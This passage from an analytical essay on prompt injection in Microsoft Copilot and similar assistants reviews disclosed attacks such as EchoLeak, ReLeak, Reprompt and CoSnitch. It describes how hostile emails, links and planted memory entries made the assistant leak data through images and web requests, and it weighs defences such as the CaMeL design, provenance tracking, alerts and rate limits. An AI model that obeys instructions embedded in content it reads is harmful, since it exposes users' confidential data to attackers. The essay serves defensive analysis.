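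Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The sequence of flaws only partly supports this. Publicity about EchoLeak probably drew more researchers to Copilot, so the number of discoveries could have risen even if the products were getting safer. Both Varonis and Cato sell security products and gain from publicity about such flaws. Attacks that Microsoft prevented by deeper repairs would also leave no public trace. The evidence is strong that certain conditions remained after Microsoft repaired particular flaws, but it can't show whether Copilot as a whole became more or less dangerous.

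The way companies register vulnerabilities may tempt them to fix individual attacks rather than the weakness those attacks share. Microsoft gave ReLeak three entries in the public register, one for each way data could get out, although all three attacks began with the same kind of email. The company can mark each entry as repaired while the model still treats the email as an instruction.

### A condition that may be permanent

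That confusion may have no complete repair. In the December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He advised them to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead, and added that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. HackingPassion quotes a similar view from OpenAI, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

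These forecasts are unproven. OpenAI benefits if customers don't expect perfect protection, though the British agency has no product to defend. Newer models are harder to fool, but that doesn't guarantee protection.

If nobody can stop the model from confusing data with instructions, that confusion fits awkwardly among the latent conditions, which must be things somebody could have changed. It is then more like a hazard, such as the heat in a reactor, which engineers contain because they cannot do without it. Microsoft could change the model's exposure to outside text and what the model was able to do after reading it. An investigator who reports only the confusion has described something that may be true of every competing product, and has not yet found a repair.

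#### Planning before reading

One way to contain the problem is to let untrusted text supply information but not determine which actions the assistant takes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design, called CaMeL, which divides the work between two language models. The first receives the user's request but not the emails or documents, and writes a short program of the steps needed, such as finding a message, extracting an address and sending a file to it. The second reads the documents and extracts the values the program needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks each action against fixed rules.

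An instruction hidden in an email therefore cannot add a step to the program. It can still corrupt a value, for instance by getting the second model to return the attacker's address instead of a colleague's, so the software tracks the source of each value. A rule can forbid sending a confidential file to an address that came from an untrusted email, or require the user to approve sending it.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with what its developers call provable security, while an agent without the defence completed 84 percent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. "Provable" means that the protection follows from the design and does not depend on how the model responds to an attack. It still requires suitable rules and correct software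 to enforce them.

A loss of seven percentage points may be acceptable for an assistant that can move money or read all of a company's files, but too large for one that only summarises public web pages. The loss is likely to fall on tasks where the assistant has to read something before it can know what to do next, and these include some of the most useful ones. If a user says "deal with the requests in this email", the assistant's actions depend partly on what the email says, so the system has to refuse, ask for approval or relax its rules.

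In a product like Copilot, the developers would also have to treat displaying an image as a way of sending data, and apply the design's rules to it. EchoLeak sent its data out through the answer, without any tool call by the model. If the second model read the attacker's email together with a confidential document, it could write a summary containing an image address, and the browser would load the image.

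CaMeL by itself would also not have stopped Reprompt, SearchLeak or the CoSnitch link, because it treats the user's request as trusted, and in those attacks the attacker's text arrived as the user's request. The repair is for the product to record that the text came from a link and treat it as untrusted until the user has read and approved it. Tracking where data came from also did well in the replications by Wang and colleagues, but it can protect only against sources that the developers have labelled correctly.

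### Detection, response and the attacker

A company that thinks only about conditions may neglect to watch for attacks. In June 2023, staff at the US State Department discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion into Microsoft's email service when an alert they had written flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft then sold only with a more expensive licence. The investigation that followed revealed that an old signing key was still valid. Nobody knew this when the alert fired, so nobody could have started by repairing that condition.

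Copilot attacks are hard to detect in this way. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that Reprompt got past the security software that companies run on employees' computers. Most of its instructions came from the attacker's server after the first request, so inspecting the link would not have revealed what data the attacker wanted. In CoSnitch, the request that carried the data looked like any other request Copilot makes for a web page. Varonis says most monitoring tools miss unusual data access by Copilot.

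This blind spot also makes each disclosure less reassuring. Cato knows of no customer affected by ReLeak, and Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. But both are outside companies without a full view of Microsoft's servers, and a stealthy theft might leave little evidence for them to find.

Alerts, like repairs, can address a token (one attack) or a type (a class of attacks). ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) advises organisations to look for suspicious links and Bing image traffic, which would help against SearchLeak but not against a leak through a generated file. Varonis also gives the broader advice to treat Copilot as an employee with privileged access and look for unusual behaviour. An alert for an assistant that suddenly searches for passwords would work whether the instruction came from an email,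 a link or a dishonest colleague.

Responding to an attack requires preparation beyond fixing the flaw that allowed it. Changing the password, closing the session and even re-registering the device are the usual steps after a break-in, but none would have removed an instruction that CoSnitch had written into Copilot's memory. The victim had to delete it in the memory settings. A company could have fixed the original flaw while its assistants were still following the attacker's instructions.

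#### Temporary blocks

Reason's criticism of tokenism concerns long-term prevention, and quick blocks are still useful until that is in place. Microsoft took about five months to repair Reprompt and about eight to repair CoSnitch. Blocking outside links from opening Copilot with a request already filled in would have disabled both attacks' links in the meantime, though users would have lost a convenient shortcut. Mostly only Microsoft could have done this in time, because customers did not know about the flaws until the repairs were ready. PromptArmor published its attack on Rovo while it still worked, so Rovo's customers could at least warn staff not to upload guides from unknown websites.

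Blocking known patterns is also useful after an attack is published, because people with little skill can then copy what took specialists months to develop. The vendor may have repaired its own product by then, but similar assistants from other companies may still be vulnerable.

A temporary block can end up as the only repair, because the deeper change seems less urgent once the original attack stops working and complaints cease. A company can reduce this risk by giving each block an owner and an expiry date, and by recording which latent condition it compensates for. If the deeper repair is late, somebody then has to decide openly to extend the block.

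#### Reducing the number of attempts

Measures against attackers work mainly by limiting how many attempts they can make. If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, cutting an attacker off after ten attempts instead of 200 lowers the chance of at least one success from 63 percent to about 5 percent. All of the model's latent conditions remain. The benefit disappears if the attacker can return under a new address, so defenders need to recognise the same attacker across several accounts. Companies can also share the addresses of servers that receive stolen data, since an attacker may reword an email many times but keep the same server.

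David C's article recommends monitoring an assistant's failed tool calls because they may be a sign that someone is refining an attack. They are also evidence about latent conditions, since they show which defences attackers are testing and which ways out they expect to find. An organisation that discards them as harmless loses some of what Reason called free lessons.

Police action could reduce attempts further, but there is little evidence of how much, because researchers know of so few prompt injections that did harm outside a test. If investigators can identify an attacker, an arrest may stop them from moving to another target, which no repair to Copilot could do.
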